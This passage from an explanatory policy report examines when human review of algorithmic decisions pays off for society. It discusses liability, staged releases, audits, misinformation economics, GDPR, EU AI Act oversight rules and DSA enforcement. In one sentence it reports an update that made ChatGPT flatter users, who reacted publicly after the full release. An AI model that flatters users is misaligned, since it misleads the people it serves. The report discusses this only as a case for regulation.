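If the algorithm is 98% accurate, each check loses the service an average of 30 cents, so the service dismisses its reviewers. But each check would gain society an average of 50 cents. With 100,000 matches a day, ending the checks costs society $50,000 a day.

### How delay and doubt widen the gap

The service would choose the same threshold as society if it had to compensate every victim in full and at once. But many victims don't know who harmed them, and those who do may take years to win a claim. The table shows how this affects the service's decision. It assumes that the service discounts future costs by 10% a year, so $1 in ten years counts as about 39 cents today.

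| What the service expects | Value it places on a correction | Its break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| It compensates every victim at once | $50.00 | 99.0% |
| It compensates one victim in ten at once | $14.00 | 96.4% |
| It compensates one victim in ten after ten years | $11.54 | 95.7% |
| It compensates nobody | $10.00 | 95.0% |
| It compensates nobody and overlooks half of its own losses | $5.50 | 90.9% |

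Hidden harm therefore widens the gap in two ways. Victims don't make the service pay for harm they can't trace, and the service underestimates what errors cost it when it can't trace its own losses. Michigan's unemployment agency gained nothing financially from correcting a false fraud finding, so only the claimants' losses could have justified checking.

### Lawsuits and safety rules

A government can make organisations take account of the harm they cause others by letting victims sue for damages, or by requiring precautions before anyone is hurt. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Shavell (1984) compares the two using four considerations: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it did, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

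Late and hidden harms are less likely to lead to lawsuits. If 100,000 people each lose $20, they lose $2 million in total, but none of them has enough at stake to hire a lawyer alone. If the harm takes fifteen years to appear, the records may be gone and the company may have closed. Cause can be impossible to prove even when the harm is certain. Suppose misleading stories on a platform raise the number of people who catch a disease from 10 in 1,000 to 12. The platform is responsible for two of the twelve cases, but each patient can show only a one in six chance of being one of those two. A court that requires proof that the platform probably caused the illness would reject all twelve claims.

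A company also can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 million runs a 1% risk of doing $1 billion of harm. Society would gain by spending up to $10 million to remove the risk, but the company would spend at most $500,000, which is 1% of what it could lose.

Liability works better when the harm is prompt, the victim knows who caused it and the company can pay. A collision involving a self-driving car often meets these conditions. The manufacturer usually knows more than a regulator about which precautions would help, and liability lets it choose the cheapest ones. Courts also act only when someone claims to have been harmed, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies too. Shavell concludes that liability should be the main control on accidents that typically lead to lawsuits, and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules.

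Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows that either liability or regulation can be the better choice if only one is used, but that using both is generally best. Regulators know too little about risks to require exactly the right precautions, and companies take too few precautions when they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. A rule can set a minimum, and the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to do more when they know of a danger that the regulator has missed.

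Lawsuits are poorly suited to misinformation because its harm is dispersed, often late and almost impossible to trace to one decision. But regulators don't know how large the harm is. Economists have therefore studied what a regulator should do before anyone knows how harmful a technology is.

### Testing on a few users first

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer who can release an algorithm to everyone at once or to a limited group first. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how much harm the algorithm does, and a large enough trial is certain to reveal it. After the trial, the developer can extend the release or withdraw the algorithm. The developer bears little or none of the harm to the public and is more optimistic about that harm than the regulator is.

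They find that a two-stage rule is best. If the expected harm is small compared with the benefits, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise the regulator limits the algorithm to a trial group and uses the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw it.

Suppose an algorithm would benefit each of a million users by $1 a year, but has a 30% chance of also doing $5 of harm per user. The expected harm is $1.50 per user, so releasing it to everyone would lose $500,000 on average in the first year. Banning it would gain nothing. A trial with 10,000 users would lose $5,000 on average. If the trial shows whether the algorithm does this harm, there is a 70% chance that the regulator can approve a release worth $1 million in the second year, an average gain of $700,000.

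A tax equal to the harm would lead to the same decision if the developer agreed with the regulator about the risk. But a developer who thinks the chance of harm is 10% expects to pay only 50 cents per user in tax, so releases the algorithm to everyone. The regulator could charge for expected harm in advance, but would have to adjust the tax to each developer's beliefs, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A limit on the number of users works without knowing those beliefs, and also when the developer could not afford to pay for a disaster.

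Some developers run such trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely. But in their model, an unregulated developer tests on more people than is best for society, because it ignores most of the harm the trial itself causes. The excess grows when users overlook harm to themselves, as they may with a flattering chatbot, because they still pay full price.

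The result depends on strong assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues measure success by the regulator's estimate of the risk, so an overly pessimistic regulator would block useful products and still look right in the model. In the 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, they concluded that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and favoured combining testing with liability. Developers in that version also chose how novel to make their algorithms, and the prospect of needing approval did not stop them from building ones that were too risky. In the later version, the algorithm already exists. If rules affect what companies build as well as what they release, there is still a case for liability alongside testing.

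### Waiting and learning through use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a technology that many industries could adopt and that improves faster than the one it would replace. The new technology might turn out to have disastrous uses, and by then some industries might be unable to give it up. They assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, however many industries use the technology. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a disaster is coming and that, if so, it arrives after ten years on average. After ten years without one, the chance falls to about 27%, and after twenty, to about 12%.

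In this model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly, starting in the industries where it could do least damage, and to speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. If the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, because its capacity for harm grows along with its usefulness and a short delay gives up little compared with the benefits still to come.

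Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too fast, and sometimes in the wrong order across industries. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. Taxes that differ by industry could correct the pace and order of adoption. If a government can't set such taxes, banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen can still help.

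Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that some harms come to light only when people use a technology. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a laboratory but change people's behavior only when millions use it. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people using the technology, and if a release can be reversed, it is best to release to everyone or to no one.

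Take the algorithm with a 30% chance of harm again. Under Gans's assumption, a trial with 1% of users has only a 1% chance of revealing the harm, so the regulator learns almost nothing. A full release loses $500,000 on average in the first year, but it reveals the truth and so allows an average gain of $700,000 in the second. If a dollar next year counts as much as a dollar now, a full release is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below one in three. (A sign error in Gans's January 2024 draft would put the limit at one in two, but correcting it doesn't change his argument.)

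Gans agrees that a permanent release calls for more caution. With the same benefits and harms, an immediate full release would then make sense only if the chance of harm were below about 11%. The limit would be 20% if no further learning were possible, so the possibility of learning more is a reason to hold back some of the release.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how many people must use an algorithm before its harms show. The OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter users fits Gans's account fairly well, since the small group of first users seemed to like it and the public reaction came within days of the full release. The false accusations in Michigan do not fit it, because calls to ten claimants would probably have revealed the problem. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans himself recommends small-scale experiments rather than a pause in development.

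Late harm is a problem for both wide release and trials. If the harm took ten years to appear, releasing the algorithm to a million people would lose $5 million on average before anyone knew. A ten-year trial with 10,000 people would lose only $50,000, but if the algorithm was harmless, everyone else would miss almost $10 million of benefits. The developer would probably have replaced the algorithm long before the trial ended. A trial is useful in such cases only if it can detect early signs of the harm, such as users coming to hold false beliefs about a treatment.

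### Inspecting an algorithm before its use

A regulator can also examine an algorithm after its developer has trained it but before it makes real decisions. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, argue that regulators rarely have this opportunity with human decision-makers. Nobody can fully describe in advance how a loan officer will use discretion, but a regulator can run a lending algorithm on test cases and see what it does.

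They illustrate the advantage with a lender who can use a risky rule that approves many borrowers or a cautious rule that approves only safe ones. If the lender's data show that a downturn is certain, the regulator wants the cautious rule. Otherwise, good times are likely but not certain, and the regulator prefers the risky rule. The lender earns more from the risky rule in both cases. The table gives the average benefit as the regulator judges it, in arbitrary units.

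| Approach | Average benefit |
|---|---|
| No rules | 2 |
| Ban on the risky rule | 2 |
| Heavy penalty after any bad outcome | 2 |
| Inspection before use | 2.75 minus the cost of an inspection |
| Inspection only after a bad outcome | 2.75 minus a quarter of that cost |

The ban prevents useful lending in good times. The heavy penalty does too, because a lender who chose sensibly could be unlucky and still have to pay. A lighter penalty would work in this example but could fail in others, for instance if the lender's data never made a downturn certain. An inspector can instead judge whether the choice was reasonable given what the lender knew at the time.

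Inspecting only after a bad outcome is the cheapest approach in the table, but it is unsuitable for hidden harm because nobody sees an outcome that would prompt the inspection. Inspecting every algorithm, or a random selection of them, costs more but does not depend on someone noticing the harm.

Inspectors also have to know what to look for. Many algorithms are too complex to examine in full, so a regulator may see only a simplified description. Gillis and colleagues point out that this description has to preserve whatever the company and the public disagree about. The health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have looked fine in a summary of its accuracy. To find the problem, an inspector would have had to ask why the software predicted costs instead of illness.

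### What platforms gain from misinformation

The video service in the advert example loses money when it makes an error, but a platform may earn money from false content, as Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024) show in *A Model of Online Misinformation*. People in their model see an article and decide whether to share it, ignore it or criticise it. They enjoy having others reshare their posts, but don't want anyone to accuse them of spreading falsehoods. The platform chooses who sees whose posts to maximise activity.

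The platform does best by showing reliable articles to everyone and unreliable ones mainly to people who agree with their message, because people who disagree would criticise them and stop them from spreading. Those who agree share the articles freely because they expect little criticism. The platform creates this "filter bubble" even though it has no preference for false content, and it has more reason to do so when society is more polarised and articles are more divisive. *AI and Social Media* extends the concern to politics. In its model, such recommendations polarise voters, and the parties become more polarised in response.

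Removing some false articles can increase the average reach of false articles. In one of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples, scaled to 1,000 users, a false article reaches 500 people if the platform removes nothing. If the platform removes 10% of false articles, the average reach falls to 450. But if it removes 40%, users reasonably conclude that the remaining articles are more likely to be true. People on both sides become willing to share them, so the platform shows them to everyone and the average reach rises to 600. The average falls below 500 again once the platform removes more than half of the false articles. At 75%, it is 250.

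Other policies can backfire in similar ways. If a platform shows where an article came from, users may assume that earlier readers have already checked it. If a regulator sets a strict limit on misinformation but audits too little, the platform may find it more profitable to break the limit and risk the fine. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that, in their model, limiting how far an algorithm can confine articles to like-minded users reduces the spread of unreliable articles if the regulator sets the limit well.

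These results show what could happen but are not estimates for any real platform. Users in the model reason perfectly and know how much the platform removes, which real users seldom do. The Facebook experiment that cut posts from like-minded sources also found no measurable effect on attitudes, so breaking up filter bubbles may achieve less than the model suggests.

In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) study the people who produce news rather than those who share it. Producers earn money when people visit their sites, and false stories are cheaper to make than true ones. Only some readers can tell the difference and ignore the false stories.

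In a simple version of their model, the share of new stories that are false is

1 − [ω/(1 − ω) × θ/(1 − θ)]^(1/(1 − σ))

Here ω is the share of readers who can recognise a false story, θ is the cost of a false story relative to a true one, and σ describes how much more time people spend reading when there is more news. The formula applies when the expression in square brackets is no greater than one. When it is greater than one, producers make no false stories.

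Suppose half of readers can recognise false stories and σ is 0.5, the value that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use in their diagrams. If a false story costs 40% as much as a true one, about 56% of new stories are false. If AI lowers the cost to 30%, the share rises to about 82%. But if 60% of readers can recognise false stories, no new stories are false at a cost of 40%. These figures are only illustrations, but they show how sensitive the share of false stories is to the proportion of readers who can recognise them.

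AI can also reduce the supply of true stories, because people who get answers from it no longer visit the sites that did the reporting. With the settings in the paper's diagrams, producers at first publish a quarter less if the share of reading time that goes to AI intermediaries rises from 20% to 40%. Later reporting also becomes harder, because it builds on earlier findings.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet treat AI and platforms as changes in technology, not as companies that make choices. They say that platforms have little incentive to keep false content from circulating unless the law holds them accountable, but they don't derive this from their model. The lack of incentive to report news is a different problem, and human reviewers at a platform can't solve it. They might remove every false story without bringing readers back to the newspaper that paid for the true one. This part of the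 argument supports payment for news and stronger intellectual property rights.

### Objections to stronger rules

Harm that nobody has measured may be small. A regulator doesn't need to know its exact size, however, to decide whether checking is worthwhile. Checks by perfect reviewers benefit society if

x > c/(1 − a) − (r + p)

At 98% accuracy, this means the external cost has to exceed $15 per error. If the best evidence suggests about $40, uncertainty about the exact figure is no reason to wait.

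The objection is much stronger if the harm is probably zero but might be large. Suppose there is a 90% chance that errors do no external harm and a 10% chance that each does $80. The average harm is $8 per error, so compulsory checks would lose 14 cents each, or $14,000 a day if the service had to check all 100,000 matches. But if the harm turned out to be $80, checking every match would gain $130,000 a day. Since there is a 10% chance of that, a study that settled the question would be worth $13,000 a day on average, and would pay for itself in about eleven weeks even if it cost $1 million. This kind of uncertainty is a better reason to give researchers access to data than to make the service hire reviewers.

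Regulators also make mistakes. If the algorithm in the trial example was harmless, limiting it to 10,000 users would deprive the other 990,000 people of a year's benefit, worth $990,000. Regulators may be too cautious because people blame them more readily for disasters than for products that arrive late. Liability can discourage innovation too. Gans cites a study in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after the prospect of wider product liability arose. One reply is that a regulator can correct an overcautious decision when the trial results come in, but cannot undo an irreversible harm. This argument supports temporary limits with a review date more strongly than permanent bans.

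Rules can also protect large companies from competition. An audit that costs $1 million adds 1 cent per user for a service with 100 million users and $10 per user for one with 100,000. Guerreiro and colleagues warn that dominant companies may also shape the rules in their own interest. For misinformation, a regulator could exempt small platforms, because false stories do less harm when few people see them. An exemption is harder to defend for software that decides who gets benefits or medical care, because a small company's error can ruin someone's life. In those cases, public funding for the tests would help.

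Finally, weak regulation can do more harm than none, as in the example where a platform removes 40% of false articles. Green similarly warns that human oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. The platform example also suggests measuring how many people see false articles instead of how many articles the platform removes. Judged by removals, the platform would seem to be doing well, even though the average false article was reaching 20% more people than before.

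### Choosing between the tools

An external cost is a reason for a government to act, but not necessarily by requiring human review. The right tool depends on who can discover the error and when.

| Situation | Most suitable tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person can recognise the error in a single case, but the organisation gains little by correcting it | Compulsory human review | False fraud findings in Michigan |
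| The error shows only when someone compares many cases | Data access and outside audits | Health software that predicted costs |
| The harm is uncertain and a limited group of users would reveal it | Testing before full release | A new chatbot |
| The regulator can count the errors and estimate the harm that each one does | A tax on errors | Adverts for known frauds |
| The victim can identify a company that is able to pay | Liability | A collision involving a self-driving car |

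Compulsory review also requires good reviewers, however large the harm is. The reviewers in the earlier example catch 70% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct decisions. If every wrong decision has an external cost of $40, the break-even accuracy is about 95.8% for society, compared with 90.3% for the service. A rule requiring review would therefore help when accuracy was between those two figures. At 98% accuracy, these reviewers create more errors than they correct, and society would lose 78 cents on every check. A larger external cost would increase the loss.

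The result is less severe if the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. Wrongly blocking a good advert may cost the service money without harming anyone else. If only the missed errors harm people outside the organisation, review by the same people at 98% accuracy roughly breaks even for society. A regulator considering compulsory review therefore needs to know how often reviewers make each kind of mistake and how it affects outsiders.

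A tax on errors lets the service choose how to reduce them. At 98% accuracy and 100,000 matches a day, a tax of $40 per error would cost the service $80,000 a day. If it had perfect reviewers, it could pay them $50,000 a day to check everything and avoid the tax. If its reviewers were poor, it could improve the algorithm instead, and halving errors would save $40,000 a day in tax. But the regulator has to know how many errors there are and roughly what each one costs other people, which rules out a tax for most misinformation.

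When harm is hidden or hard to measure, the regulator's most useful first step is often to require the service to measure its errors. The service could have people check a random sample of decisions without changing any, and share the results with the regulator and outside researchers. Checking 390 decisions a day would cost about $195, compared with $50,000 to check every match. The sample would miss errors that reviewers can't recognise, so researchers would also need data on what happened to the people affected. They could then estimate x, and the regulator could decide whether to require full review, tax the errors or leave the service alone.

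## What the law asks of human reviewers and of those who track harm

Laws that require human review mostly specify who the reviewer must be and what they must be able to do. They rarely require anyone to measure whether the reviewer catches errors. Other laws require companies to look for harm that no reviewer could see in a single decision. As of December 2026, several of these duties applied, but the EU had postponed its most detailed rules on human oversight until at least December 2027.

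### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. The right does not apply if a contract makes automation necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human look at it.

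Because of the word "solely", an organisation can avoid the article by adding a reviewer. European data protection authorities therefore say in their guidelines that the review must be more than a "token gesture" and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made the article even harder to avoid. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, even though a lender makes the final choice.

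Organisations must be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR. They might do so by showing that reviewers have time, training and the power to reverse a decision, and sometimes use that power. Neither the article nor the guidelines require organisations to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. A reviewer could have full authority and still miss most errors, as the testers who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's study did.

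The UK replaced its own version of Article 22 in February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may now automate more significant decisions, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention.

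The Act doesn't fully define "meaningful", so the regulator's interpretation matters. The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, in March 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, an employer must ensure that a person can influence a recruitment decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. By this standard, someone who reviews rejections a week later may correct errors, but the original decisions are still automated.

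Many employers fall short of this. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* summarises what the regulator learned from more than 30 employers. They often relied on recruitment software without effective human oversight. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

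The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places a similar duty on platforms when users complain about moderation. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and a platform may not decide them "solely on the basis of automated means". Platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their moderation software is and how often it may be wrong, but the DSA does not require them to publish how often their staff are wrong.

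### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems. These include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

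Developers must also enable these people to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how difficult this duty would be to enforce. A regulator can check whether a warning appears on the screen, but will find it much harder to establish whether a reviewer had the risk in mind when deciding. Awareness may also do little good, since faulty advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's trial.

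Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the Act focuses too much on developers, since automation bias depends on both the system's design and the setting in which people use it. A developer can make an override button easy to find, but the employer decides how much time a reviewer has for each case. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people trust accurate systems more, which makes them less likely to notice failures. Article 14 mentions over-reliance but doesn't require extra safeguards as a system becomes more reliable.

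The strictest rule in Article 14 is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. If each rejects 70% of false matches and they judge independently, 9% of false matches get past both, compared with 30% for one person. Two people who both trust the system too much would let more through. EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities on the grounds that the rule is disproportionate, although a false match by the police can lead to an arrest.

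Article 26 of the Act, in the Commission's edition, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed could pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. This gives legal backing to the warnings reviewers can give when accuracy drops. But those warnings depend on counting reviewers' corrections, which the article doesn't explicitly require.

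The word "effectively" is the closest Article 14 comes to a performance test. A regulator could read it as requiring evidence that reviewers catch errors, but the article sets no minimum catch rate and no limit on false overrides.

A company that adds a nominal reviewer might escape Article 22 of the GDPR, but it would still have to meet the AI Act's requirements if its system is high-risk. The Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, and according to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft makes clear that involving a person does not stop a system from being high-risk.

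### When the AI Act's rules apply

None of these oversight rules applied in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than two weeks before that date. They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

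Many systems will have longer to comply, or may never have to. If a system is already on the market when the rules start, they apply only after its design changes significantly. An insurer could therefore keep using an old program indefinitely without an Article 14 reviewer. This would be true even if the program became less accurate because the insurer's customers had changed, since its design would be the same. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. A European benefits office using a program like Michigan's today could have almost four years to comply with these rules, though the GDPR would apply in the meantime.

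The same regulation weakened a training duty that already applied. Organisations must still "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff who use AI, but they no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a sufficient level.

### American state laws

Some US states require a human to make certain health insurance decisions. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. The reviewer must be competent in the clinical issues involved and consider the patient's own records and circumstances. Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial on these grounds individually since July 2026, using independent medical judgement.

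These laws focus on refusals because a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money. California also requires insurers to review their software's performance periodically. Neither state requires an insurer to show that its physicians catch the software's errors. An insurer could test whether they do by planting errors in the cases they review.

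California's privacy regulator has adopted broader rules for decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved in a decision, a person must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. As with the GDPR, a business that has such a person involved avoids the duties that apply to automated decisions, which include offering people an opt-out or, in many cases, an appeal to a human.

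For public benefits, the human check that Michigan accepted in its settlement binds only one agency, and it came after the harm was done.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the reviewer needs | Nearest thing to a performance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Authority and competence to change the decision | General duty to demonstrate compliance |
| UK rules on automated decisions | In force | "Meaningful" involvement in the decision | General duty to demonstrate compliance |
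| DSA, complaints to platforms | In force | Appropriate qualifications | Published error indicators for the software |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Competence, training, authority and support | The system must allow "effective" oversight |
| California, health insurance | In force | A licence and relevant clinical competence | Periodic review of the software |
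| California, privacy rules | Apply from January 2027 | Ability to interpret the output and authority to change the decision | The reviewer must analyse the output |

### Duties to look for late and hidden harm

A reviewer who checks one decision at a time could not have found the bias in the health software that predicted costs. The AI Act's rules on monitoring after sale are better suited to such faults. Article 72, in the Commission's edition, requires developers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Developers must use the data to check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements. Since effective oversight is one of those requirements, a regulator could reasonably ask for data on how often reviewers catch errors. But the article doesn't mention such data, and developers would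 have to get it from the organisations that employ the reviewers.

Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights. They must report as soon as they establish that the AI probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after they or the organisation using the system become aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. One aim is to "detect risks early", according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

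All these time limits start when somebody becomes aware of the incident. If a program wrongly refuses benefits to 1,000 people and nobody connects their evictions to the program, no deadline starts. Incident reporting therefore helps spread news of harm that one organisation has found, but finding hidden harm depends on the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Organisations must keep the system's automatic records for at least six months, but a claimant who traces a lost home to a decision two years earlier could find that the records are gone.

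The 2026 regulation did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, so they began to apply in August 2026. But they probably bind few companies yet, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

The Digital Services Act already places stronger duties on the largest platforms and search engines, those that about 10% of the EU's population use each month. In *Digital Services Act*, Peers (2026), a law professor, explains that companies must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks of their services, including the risks from their algorithms. These include "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" and on public health. Companies must then reduce these risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access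 to data. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT, as a search engine, to the services covered by these duties.

Because the law covers "foreseeable" harm, a platform has to consider the harm misinformation could do before anyone has proved that it happened, though it does not have to estimate that harm exactly. But each company assesses its own risks, and a company that earns money from false content has a reason to find the risk small. Researchers' access to data is a check on this. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to ask the largest platforms for non-public data to study systemic risks in the EU. They could use such data to try to find out when a platform changed its algorithm, which was the missing fact in the dispute over Facebook's 2020 election experiment.

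### Enforcement so far

The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for breaching transparency rules, including by obstructing researchers' access to public data. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted the company's compliance plan in July. X is challenging the fine in court, and the US government has announced it will join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

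The online marketplace AliExpress received a larger fine, of €550 million, in July 2026. The Munich Eye's *EU Imposes Record Fine on AliExpress for Digital Services Act Violations* reports that the company had failed to take adequate measures against the sale of unsafe, prohibited and counterfeit products. That month the Commission also found that features of Facebook and Instagram such as infinite scrolling were addictive and violated the law, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, by Sarah K (2026) of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also concentrates on addictive design and children's safety.

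None of these cases tests how a platform should assess harm from misinformation. Damage to civic discourse is much harder to demonstrate than that a toy is dangerous or that a company refused a researcher access to data.

The case closest to the advert example came on 3 December 2026 and concerns scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission found that millions of these adverts had been viewed billions of times in the EU, and that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the harm was. According to the Commission, the risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. Among other measures, it wants Meta to verify advertisers and give human reviewers "adequate training and resources" to recognise scams.

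The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still reply. If the Commission confirms the breach, it could fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach this preliminary view. Enforcement this slow cannot act as a buffer against sudden errors, though the prospect of a fine may persuade companies to create one.

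The Commission's list of remedies includes training reviewers but not measuring how many scams they catch. Meta could measure this by planting errors for reviewers to find, because investigators can often confirm that an advert is fraudulent by following its link.

### Proposals in the US Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed any of its three main proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by Transformer, which covers AI policy. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

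The proposals differ in how much they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. These measures resemble the testing and liability that economists recommend for uncertain harms. They are less relevant to an insurer or benefits office that uses an ordinary algorithm to make thousands of decisions about individuals.

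### Green's proposal

To address the weakness of human oversight, Green would require public agencies to justify using any algorithm for a decision before they adopt one. An agency that proposed human oversight as a safeguard would also need evidence that people can oversee the algorithm effectively. The public or its representatives would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with their approval.

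Green's proposal would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Under most current rules, an agency can appoint a competent reviewer and assume that review works until someone shows otherwise. The AI Act will require public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it and to describe their human oversight, but Green would require them to test that oversight.

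Such a test need not be expensive. Suppose a benefits office gives its staff 500 old cases whose correct outcomes it already knows, together with the software's decisions, 100 of which are wrong. If the staff catch 80 of the errors and wrongly override 8 of the 400 correct decisions, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%, and their false override rate between 1% and 4%. Even with the lowest catch rate and the highest false override rate in those ranges, review would fix more decisions than it spoiled as long as the software was less than about 95% accurate. At half an hour per case and $40 an hour, the test would cost $10,000, a tiny fraction of what Michigan had to refund.

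The office should also have staff decide similar cases without the software, because testing only how well they oversee it would not show whether they decide better unaided.

A test before adoption has limits, however, because staff who know about the test may pay more attention than they will a year later, when they have seen thousands of correct decisions. The office would therefore have to repeat the test, ideally by planting errors in ordinary work. Waiting for approval can also do harm if the algorithm is useful. A year's wait for the risk score in Grimon and Mills's trial would have left some children less safe. An agency could reduce this harm by introducing the algorithm as a randomised trial, which would help families while producing the evidence.

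Green wrote his proposal for governments. A company that changes its advertising algorithm every week could hardly seek public approval for each change, but a regulator could require it to measure how well its reviewers perform and publish the results.

### How a reviewer ends up with the blame

Suppose a benefits office buys software to detect fraud, and the law requires a person to confirm each accusation. The office gives one employee 100 cases a day, which leaves less than five minutes for each. The employee can't see why the software flagged a case and needs a manager's permission to reject an accusation. When a false accusation becomes public, the file shows that the employee approved it. The manager can say that a trained person made the final decision, and the supplier can say that its software only made a recommendation.

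Even a good reviewer is exposed to this. Someone who checks 240 decisions a day for 220 days a year sees about 1,060 errors if the algorithm is 98% accurate. A reviewer who catches 70% of them will still approve more than 300. Any of these approvals may look careless to an investigator who already knows that the decision was wrong and has far more time to study it.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how blame can be divided. A self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing the road while its operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, looked at a phone. Uber had given one person the job of monitoring the car, a monotonous task that people are known to do poorly. The US National Transportation Safety Board identified the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and doing too little to counter the complacency that comes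 from watching an automated system. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The AI Act gives reviewers some protection because it requires the organisation to provide competence, authority and support, and its fines apply to companies and public bodies that break its rules. An employer could still dismiss a reviewer, and a professional body could still discipline a physician. To judge whether blaming the reviewer is fair, an investigator would need to know how much time and information the reviewer had, how often managers accepted overrides, and how many errors others missed in the same work.

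### The case for the present rules

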